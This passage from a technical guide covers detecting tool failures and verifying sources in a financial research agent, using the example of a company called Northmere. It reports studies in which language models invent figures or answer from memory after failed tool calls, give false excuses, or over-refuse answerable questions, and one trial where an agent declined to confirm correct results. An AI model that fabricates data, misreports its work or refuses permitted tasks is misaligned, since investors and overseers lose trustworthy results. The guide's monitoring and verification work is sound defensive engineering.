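The expected number is the hardest to fill in, because it has to come from somewhere other than the list itself. For share prices, the wrapper can count the trading days in the requested period. Some news services supply the total number of matches. For loans, the wrapper can check whether the amounts add up to the total debt on the balance sheet. If there is no independent figure, the wrapper should record the expected number as unknown, because copying in the number received would make every list look complete.

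A short function can then set the status:

```python
def classify(request, reply):
    if reply.has_error or not reply.has_expected_format:
        return "FAILED", "error or notice instead of data"
    if reply.items_received == 0:
        if request.may_be_empty and control_search_works():
            return "OK", "search ran and found nothing"
        return "FAILED", "no data received"
    if reply.company_id != request.company_id:
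        return "FAILED", "data from another company"
    if reply.data_date < request.oldest_useful_date:
        return "FAILED", "data too old"
    if reply.items_expected is None:
        return "PARTIAL", "completeness unknown"
    if reply.items_received < reply.items_expected:
        return "PARTIAL", "items missing"
    return "OK", "complete"
```

The developer sets `may_be_empty` to true for a news search and false for a filing or a price, so an empty result for Ostrand's 8-K would count as FAILED. For news, the function also runs a control search on the same service for a large company that is always in the headlines. If the service has reached its usage limit, the control search also comes back empty, and the Northmere search counts as FAILED. If the control search finds articles, an empty list for a company with little news coverage counts as OK.

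The control search shows that the service is working, but not that it covers small companies well. A vendor that never picked up the drill recall would pass. A complete, correctly dated reply with a wrong number would also pass, because none of these checks compares the content with a second source.

### Errors in current tool standards

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. A server that follows the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), reports a tool's failure by setting a field called `isError` to true. A refused news search might produce this (shortened) result:

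`{"isError": true, "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "News search refused: usage limit reached. No articles received."}]}`

MCP also has protocol errors, for problems such as a request for a tool that does not exist. Applications should pass results marked `isError` to the model, but they may keep protocol errors from it. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". If a wrapper reports a failed search as a protocol error, the model could be left unaware that the search failed. An accepted change to the standard, Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, addressed this problem for invalid inputs. If the model enters a date in the wrong format, it now gets the error as a tool result and can correct the call.

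Since `isError` is either true or false, it can't represent a partial result, such as data for two loans out of four. A developer can put the full record in another field, `structuredContent`, and use an output schema to require the status, dates and counts. The server must then supply them, and the application should check that it has. The specification also recommends repeating the structured data as text, which helps when an application shows the model only the text.

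The standard cannot guarantee that a server sets the flag correctly. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes cases where a server returned a success response even though the tool had failed.

The AI companies' own interfaces are similar. Anthropic calls its optional flag `is_error` and says that Claude will retry two or three times if an error shows that its call lacked a required input. OpenAI's interface lets developers put the status in the text of the result.

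### Error messages the agent can act on

An error message may also suggest what to do next, and a bad suggestion can be worse than none. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. A next step appeared in 949 of them, and about half of those steps depended on information unavailable to the server, such as whether the reader could open a terminal or change a configuration file.

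Xu and Wu then made a tool call fail mid-task and continued from that point with different messages. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, which could only call the task's tools.

| Failure | Message | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Expired login | The cause alone | 82% |
| Expired login | The cause and a terminal command to run | 45% |
| Expired login | The cause and the name of the login tool | 84% |
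| Usage limit | "Operation failed." | 59% |
| Usage limit | The cause alone | 5% |
| Usage limit | The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| Usage limit | The cause and the call to repeat after a few seconds | 88% |

GPT-6 Astra, the largest model, completed 75% of the expired-login tasks when the message gave only the cause, but only 6% when it also gave the terminal command. With the command included, the model usually stopped and left the repair to the user, even though it had a login tool.

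The results for usage limits should be read with caution, because in this test the repeated call always worked at once. On EDGAR, repeated requests can extend a ten-minute block, and these agents had no clock to time a wait. A financial agent's software should wait and retry on its own, and report the failure to the model only after it gives up. Xu and Wu also measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they were honest, and an agent that stops at a usage limit and says so has not misled anyone.

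### Models that answer from memory anyway

A clear message helps only if the model acts on it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested this with 557 general-knowledge questions and an index of Wikipedia passages. They removed every passage that could answer a question, so that the correct response was "unknown", and varied what the search tool returned. The table averages the results for Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 over the two sets of questions. (The averages in the paper's text are higher, apparently because they include a third model.)

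| What the search tool returned | "Unknown" or similar |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 21% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 24% |
| An empty list | 70% |
| A bare code, `NULL_RESULT` | 70% |
| The code and an explanation that it found nothing reliable | 76% |
| The explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 89% |

In the experiment, adding a warning to irrelevant passages made almost no difference, while withholding them made a large one. So when a result is FAILED, the wrapper should send the record without the payload. When a result is PARTIAL, the model may receive two loans with a note that two others are missing, and add up the two it has anyway. For any calculation that needs every row, it would be safer to withhold the rows and use the balance sheet total instead. An incomplete list of news articles can still go to the model, because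 each article is useful by itself. This advice is an inference, since the experiment did not test incomplete tables.

A message that the tool had found nothing had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. They answered "unknown" 3.2% of the time with the message, compared with 1.4% with the ordinary tool. They mostly answered from memory, and were right in 39% of cases and wrong in about 43%.

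A system prompt that told these two models to answer "unknown" when they lacked supporting evidence worked better than the message, but raised the rate only to 17.3%. Signalling failures worked much better in Sethi and colleagues' test, perhaps because every name in it was fictional and the model had nothing to remember. For a well-known company, a developer should use both the message and the prompt, but not expect them to be enough.

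### Prompts that name a failure

Sethi and colleagues also tested changes to the system prompt. The most successful one required the model to begin its answer with one of two lines:

```
retrieval_status: OK
retrieval_status: FAILED
```

The model had to choose FAILED if the tool had not returned a usable value, for example because the result was empty, redacted or unreadable. The researchers compared this with two weaker instructions on the same 688 questions:

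| System prompt | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| "Use the tool's value", with no defence | 14.10% |
| The same, plus an instruction to check the value | 6.54% |
| An instruction to check the value instead | 4.51% |
| "Use the tool's value", plus a check and the status line | 0.87% |

The last figure is six answers out of 688. All three changes call for a check, but only the status line gives the model something definite to write when the check fails, which Sethi and colleagues think explains its success. The two weaker versions switched order under a different test procedure, so the gap between 6.54% and 4.51% means little.

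The line also worked in the prompts of three agent frameworks, although less well:

| Framework | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the subject areas) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

Software can also read the line, and it should treat a missing line as a warning. Over 99.6% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports, while 46% to 49% of the answers that omitted the line were fabrications. A correct line does not guarantee that the text below it is true, because some answers correctly reported FAILED but then gave a false excuse.

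The test did not measure false alarms. Every payload was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have had a perfect score. In ordinary use most calls succeed, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce enough of them to outnumber the real ones. If 20 of 1,000 calls fail and the model marks all 20 correctly, but also writes FAILED for 5% of the 980 good results, then 49 of its 69 warnings, or about seven in ten, would be wrong.

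The published results for the line all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash answering one question with one tool. A Northmere report based on 30 calls would need one line per call. The software could then compare each line with the wrapper's record and stop the report if the wrapper recorded FAILED but the model wrote OK.

A general appeal to honesty does less. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of runs, and the share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% to 44.9%). The effect depended on whether the agent could see the fault:

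| Fault | Fabricated without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Login required | 13% | 7% |
| Network error | 14% | 10% |
| Partial result | 38% | 40% |

An agent that unknowingly adds up only half of a sales table cannot disclose the omission. The record's counts of items received and expected show the agent that data is missing, which an instruction to be honest cannot do.

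### When to retry

Kaynar and colleagues wrote a set of recovery rules for the Monitor, their supervising model. They are a sensible starting point for ordinary software as well:

| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| Timeout, network error or locked database | Retry once or twice, then change source or report the failure |
| Permission denied or login required | Do not retry; use another source or report the failure |
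| Not found | Look up the correct name; do not guess the contents |
| Malformed or partial data | Retry once, then treat the data as unavailable |

In their tests, a retry after a temporary fault had a 50% chance of success, so two retries would fix 75% of such faults. Two quick retries will probably both fail during a real outage that lasts for hours. If the agent switches to another source, the record must show the new one.

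These rules apply only to fetching data. A broker may accept an order and then lose the connection before confirming it, so an agent that repeats the order after a timeout could buy the shares twice. According to HKUDS, Vibe-Trading keeps such an order "unresolved" until it has checked with the broker.

### When to stop the report

An agent that stops at every missing input would rarely finish a report, so the developer has to decide in advance which inputs are essential. A simple test is whether a plausible bad value could change the recommendation. If Northmere's debt might be $60 million or $160 million and the rating depends on which, the report cannot give a rating without the actual figure.

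For a question about holding shares before results, the rules might be:

| Missing input | What the report may still contain |
|---|---|
| Latest 10-Q or 10-K, or any 8-K since | Background only; no valuation or rating |
| Current share price | The company's results; no valuation or rating |
| News since the last filing | A valuation with a warning at the top; no rating |
| Some of the loans | Total debt from the balance sheet; no list of loans |
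| ESG rating or company history | Everything else, with a note of what is missing |

Software should enforce these rules, and the rating field needs a value such as "not rated", much like REVIEW in TradingAgents. Vibe-Trading applies a similar rule to calculations. HKUDS reports that if a valuation lacks a required input, Vibe-Trading returns an error naming that input instead of calculating a value.

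The reader needs to see the same information. According to HKUDS, Vibe-Trading now shows unmeasured profits and losses as "unavailable" instead of zero. It also marks drawdowns, the falls in a portfolio's value from a peak, as unavailable if a return is missing from the middle of the period, because an empty list would suggest that the portfolio had never fallen.

For Northmere, the top of the report might read:

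> **This report gives no rating.** The news search failed at 9:14 a.m. on 2 November after two retries, so the report does not cover news after 6 August. The share price is from 30 October, and the accounts are for the quarter to 30 June.

A program can write this notice directly from the records, so the model cannot leave it out or soften it. For a company that had a quiet October, the same program would write, "The news search ran normally and found no articles from 1 October to 2 November." The investor can then tell the two cases apart.

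### The risk of refusing too often

The evidence suggests that most models answer when they should decline, which is the opposite of the worry that an agent with so many reasons to stop will become useless. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun et al., 2026) tested 13 models on business questions from fields including finance and law, using documents that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 did best but declined in only 42.7% of cases, while Qwen3-30B-Instruct declined in 6.6%.

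Some of the prompts included explicit rules for handling missing or conflicting evidence. All 13 models detected conflicts between documents more often with such rules, but only two became clearly better at declining when the answer was missing. The prompts with rules used different questions from those without, so other differences may have contributed. The result still suggests that models have trouble detecting that an answer is missing when they are given plausible documents, even when instructed to check. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the unusable value was usually obvious, which may be why the status line worked so well there.

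The objection is right about some models, however. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and documents so that some became unanswerable while others stayed answerable. GPT-4o almost never answered when it should have declined (4.3% of cases), but it wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable questions. Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind tended to make more of the other (correlation −0.78). The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. *RefusalBench* also found that training with examples of preferred answers improved refusals in one family of models, so the ability is not fixed.

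Caution does not always lead to fewer correct answers. Chandradevan and colleagues' system prompt made five models answer "unknown" more often when the evidence was missing. Their accuracy on questions answerable from the index changed by between −2.0 and +3.4 percentage points.

Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. Chandradevan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether search results were good enough. It caught 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also rejected results for 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. A lighter check, set to limit false alarms to about 5%, caught only 16% and 37% of the unanswerable questions. Checking price and filing results is easier, because a wrapper can compare dates, identifiers and counts without judging what a passage means.

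False alarms add up over a long report. If each check wrongly fails 1% of good results and all 30 inputs are essential, false alarms will stop about 26% of sound reports. With five essential inputs, the share is about 5%, which is a good reason to mark few inputs as essential.

An agent can also fail at the final step, when it reports results to the user. In four small trials of Vibe-Trading, the agent calculated and saved every result correctly, yet in one it declined to confirm the results. Four trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but an evaluation of only the saved numbers would have missed it.

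### How to test the whole system

A developer can measure fabrication and over-refusal together by running each question twice, once with good data and once with a fault. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a paired design of this kind to test whether agents know when not to act. For the Northmere agent, the conditions could include:

| What the tool returns | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Complete data | A normal answer with no warning |
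| An empty list after a successful search | "The search ran and found no news" |
| An empty list because of a usage limit | "The news search failed" |
| A timeout or server error | One or two retries, then a report of the failure |
| A block page instead of an article | No claims from that article |
| Two of four loans | No total based on the two loans |
| Last quarter's filing in place of the latest | No rating, and a note that the latest filing is missing |
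| Another company's filing | No figures from that filing |
| Data from a backup vendor | A normal answer that cites the backup vendor |

Developers should run these tests first on the wrapper, without a model, and then on the full agent. The wrapper is ordinary code, so they can run thousands of cases cheaply to check whether it sets the right status. If the agent fabricates after a correct FAILED record, the fault lies with the model or the prompt, and improving the wrapper will not help.

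Most of the tests should use invented companies, with accounts served from the developer's own computer, so that the agent cannot answer from memory. But these tests cannot show whether the agent would fall back on memory for a company like Apple, as Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 fell back on general knowledge. A smaller set should therefore ask about famous companies while the tool is broken, so that any figure in the answers must have come from somewhere else.

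Live services need to be tested continually because vendors change their limits and formats without warning. The control search can run every few minutes. If it comes back empty, the software should treat empty results from that vendor as unreliable, including any received since the last successful control search.

A test that finds no fabrications is stronger evidence when it includes more runs. If an agent fabricates in a share *p* of faulty runs, the chance of seeing no fabrications in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1% and 300 runs, that chance is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 4.9%. So if 300 faulty runs produce no fabrications, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*.

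| Runs without a fabrication | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This limit applies only to the mix of faults in the test. If the 300 runs are spread evenly over ten faults, each fault has 30 runs, and the limit for any one of them is 9.5%. Asking the same ten questions 30 times each is also weaker evidence than asking 300 different ones, because runs of the same question are not independent.

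Even if the true rate were 1%, the share of reports with a fabricated input would fall from 31% to about 2% in the earlier example of 100 calls with 2% silent failures.

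## Verifying sources before a report is released

Some models invent figures even after a clear failure message, so the finished text needs checking too. Six checks are available, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort, because a sentence that fails one of them does not need a more demanding check.

Suppose the Northmere report contains this sentence, with a link to the 10-Q of 6 August:

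> Net sales in the second quarter were $418.9 million.

The filing gives $212.4 million for the three months to 30 June. The $418.9 million is the total for the first six months, and the agent copied it from the next column.

| Check | Result for the sentence | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address is in the fetch log with a valid result | Pass | Pages the agent never opened | Opened pages that do not support the claim |
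| The link works | Pass | Dead and invented addresses | Working links to the wrong page |
| The quoted passage is in the stored text | Pass | Invented quotations and figures | Real figures with the wrong meaning |
| The figure matches the company's tagged data | Fail | Wrong periods, units and companies | News, forecasts and other untagged facts |
| A second model finds that the passage supports the claim | Uncertain | Claims that go beyond the passage | Small errors in plausible sentences |
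| An independent source confirms the claim | Fail | Errors in the source itself | Errors that both sources share |

### Looking up citations in the fetch log

The software looks up each cited address in the fetch log. A citation passes if the agent downloaded that page and the wrapper marked the result as valid. The lookup takes almost no time, and it would have caught the Volkswagen page that an agent cited without requesting it.

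The log has to distinguish pages the agent opened from addresses that only appeared in search results. The comparison should ignore harmless differences, such as a tracking code at the end of an address, or it will reject good citations.

A developer can also have the model cite a record number instead of writing a web address. The software then inserts the matching link. Rao and colleagues similarly suggest limiting agents to links they have visited, but did not test this.

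### Signed records of tool calls

Anyone with access to an ordinary log can edit it, so a bank that must show a client or regulator what its agent read may want stronger evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NABAOS, a system that creates a receipt for every tool call. The receipt records the tool, the time, the number of results, a few key facts, and a hash of both the request and the reply. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model is never given, so the model cannot forge a receipt for a call that never happened.

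NABAOS then compares the agent's claims with the receipts. Basu tested it on 1,800 prepared responses, two thirds of which contained a planted error. It caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 78.4% of citations to sources the agent had never fetched. It raised false alarms on 4% of the responses without errors and added about 12 milliseconds per response. Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average 87%.

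The system can miss a silent tool failure because it accepts the claim that nothing was found if the receipt shows zero results. If a usage limit produced an empty list for Northmere, the receipt would be genuine, and "no news was found" would count as verified. The receipts in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) have separate fields for whether the call ran, whether it succeeded and any error code. These fields could expose the failure if the wrapper fills them in correctly.

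Who holds the signing key also matters. NABAOS uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* uses signatures that outsiders can check but not create, though the agent's operator could still sign a false record. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving the request attest to it instead. For the Northmere search, that service would be the news vendor.

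Commercial products offer little of this kind of verification so far. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so its API can confirm their origin, while Amazon's Bedrock service logs calls without signing each one. A signature on a model's reasoning does not prove what a news service returned. Even a perfect receipt proves only what data the tool sent, not that the data is correct.

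### Testing links with urlhealth

A program can request each cited address to see whether it still opens. Rao and colleagues, who measured how many links in AI answers are dead or invented, also released urlhealth, a free 83-line program for this purpose. It gives each link one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| LIVE | The site returns code 200 |
| DEAD | The site returns code 404 ("not found"), but the Wayback Machine has a copy |
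| LIKELY_HALLUCINATED | The site returns code 404, and the archive has no copy |
| UNKNOWN | The site returns another code or does not connect |

The researchers let three models use urlhealth while answering 435 questions. The models could test their links and replace bad ones before finishing.

| Model | Non-resolving links without urlhealth | With urlhealth | Reduction | Average rounds of correction |
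|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79 times | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26 times | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4 times | 4.1 |

Part of the variation comes from the starting rates, since Claude had the fewest bad links to remove. So few of Gemini's links were still bad that a handful more would have halved its 79. The procedure also differed, because Google's interface did not allow Gemini to search and test links at the same time. Claude and GPT-5.1 could do both at once, while Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links afterwards.

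How well the model used the tool also mattered. In an earlier trial, the small model GPT-5 nano called urlhealth but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. About 7.5% of its final links were bad, and 48 invented addresses survived, some after as many as 14 rounds. Software that automatically deletes flagged links would not depend on the model to remove them.

The rates below 1% leave out links labelled UNKNOWN, which made up 10% to 20% of the total. When the researchers opened 600 such links in a real browser, 89% led to a working page or to a paywall or block on a working site, and the other 11% were dead. If that share also holds for the corrected answers, another 1% to 2% of their links were dead. An UNKNOWN label is therefore a poor reason to delete a citation, especially if the fetch log holds a copy of the page.

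Replacing a dead link can also create a new fault, because the model may cite a working page it has not read. The experiment measured whether links opened, which doesn't show that the model read the pages. Each replacement should therefore go back through the fetch-log check.

### Finding the quotation in the stored text

The model can also supply a short quotation for each claim, and a program can then search for that quotation in the text the agent received. The program should search the stored copy, because the live page may have changed. If the agent received a block page instead of an article about Northmere's recall, the program will not find the quotation.

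*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks financial figures by having a language model supply a word-for-word quotation for each number. Ordinary code discards the quotation if it does not occur in the evidence or does not contain the number, and the system cannot accept a claim that has lost its required evidence. This keeps invented quotations from being used as support, but the model can still attach the wrong period or unit to a real quotation.

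The Northmere sentence passes because $418.9 million does appear in the filing. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, call this error "right number, wrong account". They asked Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 540 questions about SEC filings. Depending on the model, 67.5% to 81.8% of the faulty claims were of this kind. Some examples:

| Claim | What the filings show |
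|---|---|
| The investment group Point72 held 256 shares in Take-Two Interactive | One member firm held 256; the group held 2,854,645 |
| A deferred-pay figure at JPMorgan was $0.54 million | It was $542, because the column was in dollars and not thousands |
| The part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year was $7,832 million at the end of fiscal 2026 | That figure came from the first-quarter report; the year-end figure was $9,227 million |

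These percentages are probably higher than in an ordinary investment report, because 420 of the questions were about share ownership or executives' deferred pay, where units and groupings are easy to confuse. The category also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. But the results show that finding a number in the cited document is weak evidence that the claim is true.

### Matching figures to XBRL

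US companies attach machine-readable tags to the figures in their financial statements, using a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). The tags identify what a number measures, the company, the period and the unit. A program can look up Northmere's net sales from 1 April to 30 June 2026, in dollars, and find $212.4 million. It must match both the start and end dates, because a program that compares only the end date could accept the total for the six months to 30 June, $418.9 million.

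Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, extend this to calculated figures such as margins. Their system takes the inputs from the tags, and the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. It works out the value independently of the model's answer, then accepts the answer if:

|calculated value − reported value| ≤ half a unit in the filing's last digit

For a filing that reports to the nearest $0.1 million, the margin is $0.05 million. The Northmere sentence is wrong by $206.5 million. If the system cannot find the inputs or the formula, it abstains.

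In tests with six models and three sets of questions, VeriFin accepted no answer known to be wrong. When the model Qwen3-30B answered 600 questions, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong. VeriFin also rejected 63 of that model's correct answers. One cause of such errors was matching a figure to the wrong year. Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from XBRL calculations, which suits their method. On 67 questions from FinanceBench, an existing test about company filings, VeriFin abstained 18% to 51% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the answers.

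FinVerify adds checks on publication dates, comparability and financial definitions. Guan and colleagues tested it on 357 longer answers from financial agents:

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 120 of 190 | 155 of 167 |
| FinVerify | 21 of 190 | 69 of 167 |

FinVerify let far fewer errors through, but it also held back 98 correct answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33. Someone would have to review those by hand. The test also favoured FinVerify, because the judge had no access to the filing tables that FinVerify used, and the researchers had designed the checks after studying the same 190 wrong answers.

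In their analysis, a language model sorted those 190 errors by cause. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to accounting errors such as faulty arithmetic. This suggests checking the evidence first, since repeating an agent's calculations would catch few mistakes.

XBRL does not cover everything an investor needs. *FinVerBench* (2026) began with 50 large US companies and dropped seven, mainly because financial companies used non-standard tags or key items were missing. *FinReporting* (2026) used XBRL filings for the United States and Japan but had to rely on PDFs for China. XBRL tags also cannot confirm news stories, such as one about a recalled drill.

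### Asking a second model

Checking a claim without tags requires reading the cited passage. A second language model can do this and decide whether the passage supports the claim.

Checking whether a source supports a claim seems easier when the passage is short. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers with word-for-word quotations, a model agreed with one human annotator on 91% of 70 examples and with the other on 89%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 91%. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested a model on citations in long research reports. The model agreed with researchers only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and in 85% of the disagreements it accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. The studies differed in subject and method, so passage length may not be the only reason for the gap.

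For the Northmere sentence, the result probably depends on whether the passage given to the second model includes the column headings, which show that $418.9 million covers six months. The model can't determine the period from the row of numbers alone.

Small errors are especially hard to catch. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a small model to check financial claims. The model caught only 71.4% of errors when the false figure was within 5% of the true one. About half of its false alarms involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and nearly a third involved figures that companies had later restated.

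A checker can also verify only the claims it receives. *GANDR* (2026), which audits legal answers, acknowledges that its human validation could not detect claims lost when the software split an answer into parts. Checks on a financial report could have the same gap if the software skips a sentence.

### The Monitor

Kaynar and colleagues' Monitor uses ordinary code where possible and a language model for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervises the agent while it works. Once an error appears, the supervisor reads the record after each step and can send the agent up to five instructions per run, for example to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed.

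When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor applies four stages:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool outputs. It objects if none of them appears.
2. **Surface.** If the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to restate its result.
3. **Recompute.** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code calculates it from the retrieved rows and objects if the answer differs.
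4. **Drift.** For the remaining cases, a language model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

The recalculation has to run before the grounding stage can reject a figure. Suppose Northmere has loans of $70 million, $40 million, $50 million and $20 million, and the agent correctly reports a total of $180 million. No tool returned that total, so the grounding stage alone would reject it.

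An objection does not block the answer. The agent can revise it and submit it again once, so a mistaken objection need not destroy good work. Across 2,100 runs in each condition, the results were:

| Outcome | No Monitor | Code stages only | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabricated after partial data | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

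Fabrication fell for all four agents. The share of correct answers rose for three of them but fell by 5.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the overall gain may come from the supervisor's advice rather than the final checks, because Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than any of the agents it supervised.

An early version of the check asked a model whether the final answer was fabricated. It issued 118 vetoes, which affected 46 wrong answers and 39 correct ones. The model did not have the correct answer, so it could not verify its judgment. It may also have rejected correct answers that an agent had reached another way after an error. The later version asks the model only whether the answer fits the question, which it can judge from the text.

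Both the code and the supervisor largely miss partial data. If the agent adds up only two of Northmere's four loans, the recalculation gives the same total because it uses the same two rows. Since the tool reported no error, the supervisor may never start. In 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, the Monitor did not act.

### When two outlets repeat one wrong story

The previous checks compare a claim with its source. If the source itself is wrong, only outside evidence can reveal that. A news agency's report on the August results would give quarterly sales of $212.4 million and expose the error in the Northmere sentence. The report would not show that Northmere's accounts are right, because the agency took the figure from the company.

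The same problem affects news. Suppose an outlet gets a certain kind of story wrong with probability *p*, and the next outlet copies it without checking with probability *c*. If it does not copy, it makes its own mistakes at the same rate. The chance that both are wrong is:

*p* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*)

| Chance that the second outlet copied | Chance that both are wrong, if *p* is 5% |
|---|---|
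| 0% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 4.05% |
| 100% | 5% |

When outlets often copy one another, a second article adds almost no evidence. In the United Airlines case, an agent that counted outlets would have found three sources for the bankruptcy, all based on one old article.

The software should count the independent origins of a claim rather than the articles that repeat it. Signs of a shared origin include the same unusual wording, a credit to the same news agency or a link to the same social media post. If two articles about a Northmere takeover both cite one anonymous account, the software should list them in the report as a single source. An 8-K filing or a statement by the supposed buyer would be better confirmation.

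### Checking evidence before the agent writes

Checks can also start before the agent writes, by keeping unsuitable passages away from it. Chi, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FinSAgent*, built such a system for questions about SEC filings. Five specialised agents search for general, numerical, market, legal and company evidence, using summaries of the available filings to choose their search terms. A program then adjusts each passage's relevance score:

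new score = old score × (1 − *λ* × (1 − *v*))

Here *v* is the estimated probability that the passage is valid evidence, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate uses 31 features, such as the page number and whether the passage shares numbers or years with the question.

Suppose an investor asks about Northmere's main risks, and *λ* is 0.3. A standard legal paragraph scores 0.90 with a *v* of 0.05, while a paragraph about battery fires scores 0.85 with a *v* of 0.24. The new scores are 0.64 and 0.66, so the battery-fire paragraph, which describes Northmere's own problem, now ranks above legal wording that appears in hundreds of filings.

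As simpler safeguards, the instructions require the numerical agent to state units and periods, show its calculations and write "Not found in provided data" when a figure is missing.

In a blind comparison, human raters judged 66% of FinSAgent's answers fully correct, compared with 52% and 40% for two other multi-agent systems. They rated only 50 answers per system, so FinSAgent's lead over the better rival is seven answers and could be due to chance. When FinSAgent used the same model as its rivals, automatic grading on FinanceBench gave it 3.32 out of 5 for correctness, above the two multi-agent systems (3.17 and 3.05) but slightly below FinGPT, a single agent with search tools (3.35).

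FinSAgent took 38 seconds per answer, compared with 71 and 155 seconds for the other multi-agent systems. Hallucination was still its most common error, and some answers contained numerical precision errors. The gate acts before the model writes the answer, so it cannot catch a figure that the model miscopies afterwards. The tests did not include broken tools.

### Cost and delay

The automatic checks can be quick for a Northmere report with 30 claims and 15 links. Basu estimates that fetching a cited page again takes 200 to 500 milliseconds, so fetching all 15 one after another would take at most about eight seconds. FinGround's small model takes up to about a third of a second for nearly every claim, or roughly ten seconds for all 30. Guo and colleagues put their system's total cost at $0.003 per question. The Monitor costs more because it made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run,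 mostly to supervise the agent while it worked.

These delays hardly matter to someone deciding on Monday whether to hold shares until Thursday. They could matter to an agent that trades within seconds of a news story, although it could also lose the most if the story is false.

Independent confirmation takes far longer when a person does it. At five minutes per claim, checking 30 claims takes two and a half hours. It is more practical to reserve manual confirmation for the few claims that could change the rating, such as those about quarterly sales, debt or a takeover bid.

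The developer also has to decide what happens when a claim fails. Asking the model to fix the claim works better if the request specifies what is wrong. In an exploratory test by Hall and colleagues, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers after one attempt with specific feedback and 6.5% after a general request to try again, though the two groups of answers were not the same. Rewriting can also introduce errors, as FinGround did in 4.1% of the claims it rewrote, so a corrected sentence has to pass the checks again. If it still fails, the software should delete it and withhold any rating that depends on it.
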